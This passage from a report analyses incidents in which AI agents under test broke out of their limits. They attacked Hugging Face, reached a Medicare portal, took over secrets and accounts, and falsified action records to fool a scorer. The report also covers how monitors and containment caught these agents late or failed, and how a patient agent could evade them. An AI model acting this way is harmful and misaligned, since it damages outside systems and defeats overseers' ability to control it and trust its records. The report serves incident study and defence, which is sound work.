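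Wiedermann-Moeller thinks catching this in May could have prevented the July attack. That is plausible, but only if OpenAI had responded more forcefully than it did in July. Its agents were back on the internet less than two days after it rebuilt the compromised software. An early warning would have helped most if OpenAI had stopped the tests until it understood why the agents kept trying to get out.

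### Stopping the agents

On 19 July the monitoring tool raised its alarm at 12:03 UTC, and responders began to stop the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents gained access to 956 stored secrets, including the monitoring tool's own credentials. A monitoring tool that runs inside the same systems as the agents can become one of their targets.

Over the next day, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym entirely, disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. By 23 July it had shut down all the work it knew of that used models from the research model's family. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

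Hugging Face could only shut the agents out of its own systems, and they remained active inside OpenAI for another six days. OpenAI could complete the containment because it controlled both the computers and the model. It would have lost that advantage if an agent had copied the model to a machine outside the company.

Ending the agents' runs was not enough either, because some of the agents active on 19 July used a different research model and benefited from material that earlier agents had left behind. Responders also had to rebuild the affected systems.

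### Delays in other cases

OpenAI's agents also gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, on 18 June. OpenAI knew about this in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. Such a delay matters because the victim has to check its own logs and may have to change its passwords.

In a test that the UK's AI Security Institute ran on the live internet, a human software maintainer rejected malicious code from an agent. This is the only case here in which a person is known to have blocked a harmful step before it took effect. A maintainer needs the time and skill to read the code, but doesn't need special knowledge of AI or to know whether a person or an AI wrote it.

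In September OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got round a restriction on internet access. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* dates the incident to 20 September. OpenAI then said it would also pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI has said it will resume training only when it is confident it has additional safeguards.

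| Incident | Began | Who or what noticed | Time to notice | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' messages at OpenAI | 12 May | An OpenAI team, around 26 May | About 14 days | The behaviour continued |
| Probing of Hugging Face | 13 May | An outside researcher | More than 3 months | OpenAI notified Hugging Face |
| Access to the Medicare portal | 18 June | Unknown; OpenAI knew in August | At most 44 to 74 days | OpenAI told the government after 84 days |
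| Takeover of shared software at OpenAI | 26 June | OpenAI's monitoring tool, 27 June | About 1 day | OpenAI took the software offline on 5 July |
| Attack on Hugging Face, as seen by Hugging Face | 11 July | AI-assisted monitoring | Less than 2½ days | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July |
| The same attack, as traced by OpenAI | 11 July | OpenAI staff, 20 July | 9 days | OpenAI shut down the model |
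| UK live-internet test | Unknown | A human maintainer | Unknown | The maintainer rejected the code |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI stopped the run |

Of the detections with known dates, the quickest did the least good. OpenAI's tool raised an alarm a day after agents took over the shared software, but the agents kept their access for another eight days. Hugging Face took longer to notice the attack on its own systems but then ended it.

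### Reading the agents' reasoning

OpenAI's main change was to extend its monitoring of chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. OpenAI had focused on its internal coding agents and monitored research tests less closely. It now also monitors the training and testing of its leading models, and it aims to cover every task where a model can use tools.

OpenAI also wants to respond faster. Its monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and the most serious alarms will page staff at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that an alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds to an alarm.

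Under this schedule, OpenAI would have paused the 19 July tests by about 13:03, before the agents reached the stored secrets at 14:43, even if notification and checking had each taken the full 30 minutes. The rule also requires staff to stop an activity when they are unsure about it, whereas in June the staff on call let the test continue.

OpenAI says that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The claim is believable because the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing. But this test is easier than monitoring in real use, because OpenAI already knew what had happened. The outside investigators did not examine how well the safeguards worked.

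The monitor might have been even more useful during training. When OpenAI searched the reasoning from earlier training runs, it found that agents had increasingly explored systems they were not supposed to touch. Training had sometimes rewarded this exploration because it helped the agents complete their tasks. If staff had caught this at the time, they could have changed the training before the model took the test.

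OpenAI has also said that its newest model is harder to monitor through its written reasoning, so the July agents are a poor guide to how well the same monitor will work on later ones. Some of OpenAI's other changes do not depend on what a model writes. These include extra sensors on its computers, decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and regular tests of whether the controls still work.

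OpenAI's coding product already had another safeguard that might have helped, a second model that can review risky actions before they take effect. In preliminary tests on records of the July incident, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI had left out such safeguards during ExploitGym to measure the models' full abilities. That is a sensible way to measure ability, but it meant the least restricted agents had fewer guardrails than customers' agents have. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

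### Agents that made little effort to hide from people

In about 7 per cent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that the investigators studied, a July agent had made the record of an action misleading. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, which they wrongly believed would check how they had found their answers. Greenblatt, summarising the investigation, writes that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

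All the falsified records the investigators saw were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out that they had missed subtler ones. The transcripts were far too long for people to read in full, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search them, although that model had produced about 5 per cent of the activity under investigation. Its search missed at least one case of tampering, and a model may share blind spots with the agents it is checking.

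None of the agents in these incidents is known to have improved itself or tried to stay hidden from people for long. The July agents became more effective as a group by sharing discoveries and dividing up work, but that is different from training a better successor. So the incidents show that people can detect and stop general agents that behave conspicuously, though often late and partly with outside help. An agent that knew about the monitors and was willing to wait could be much harder to find.

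For the same reason, the recorded delays probably understate how long detection takes. An incident enters the table only after somebody notices it, so the longest delays, which have not ended yet, are missing.

If two groups search for incidents independently, comparing their lists gives an estimate of how many incidents both missed. Suppose a company finds 20 incidents and outside researchers find 10, of which 5 are also on the company's list. The company has then found half of the outsiders' incidents. If it has also found half of all incidents, there are 40 in total. The two groups together know of 25, so 15 remain undiscovered.

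Real searches are not independent, because both groups find conspicuous incidents most easily, so the true number of missed incidents would probably be higher than the estimate. The method does not help with an agent that neither group could detect. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the July attack was "a major warning shot" and that it might be the last.
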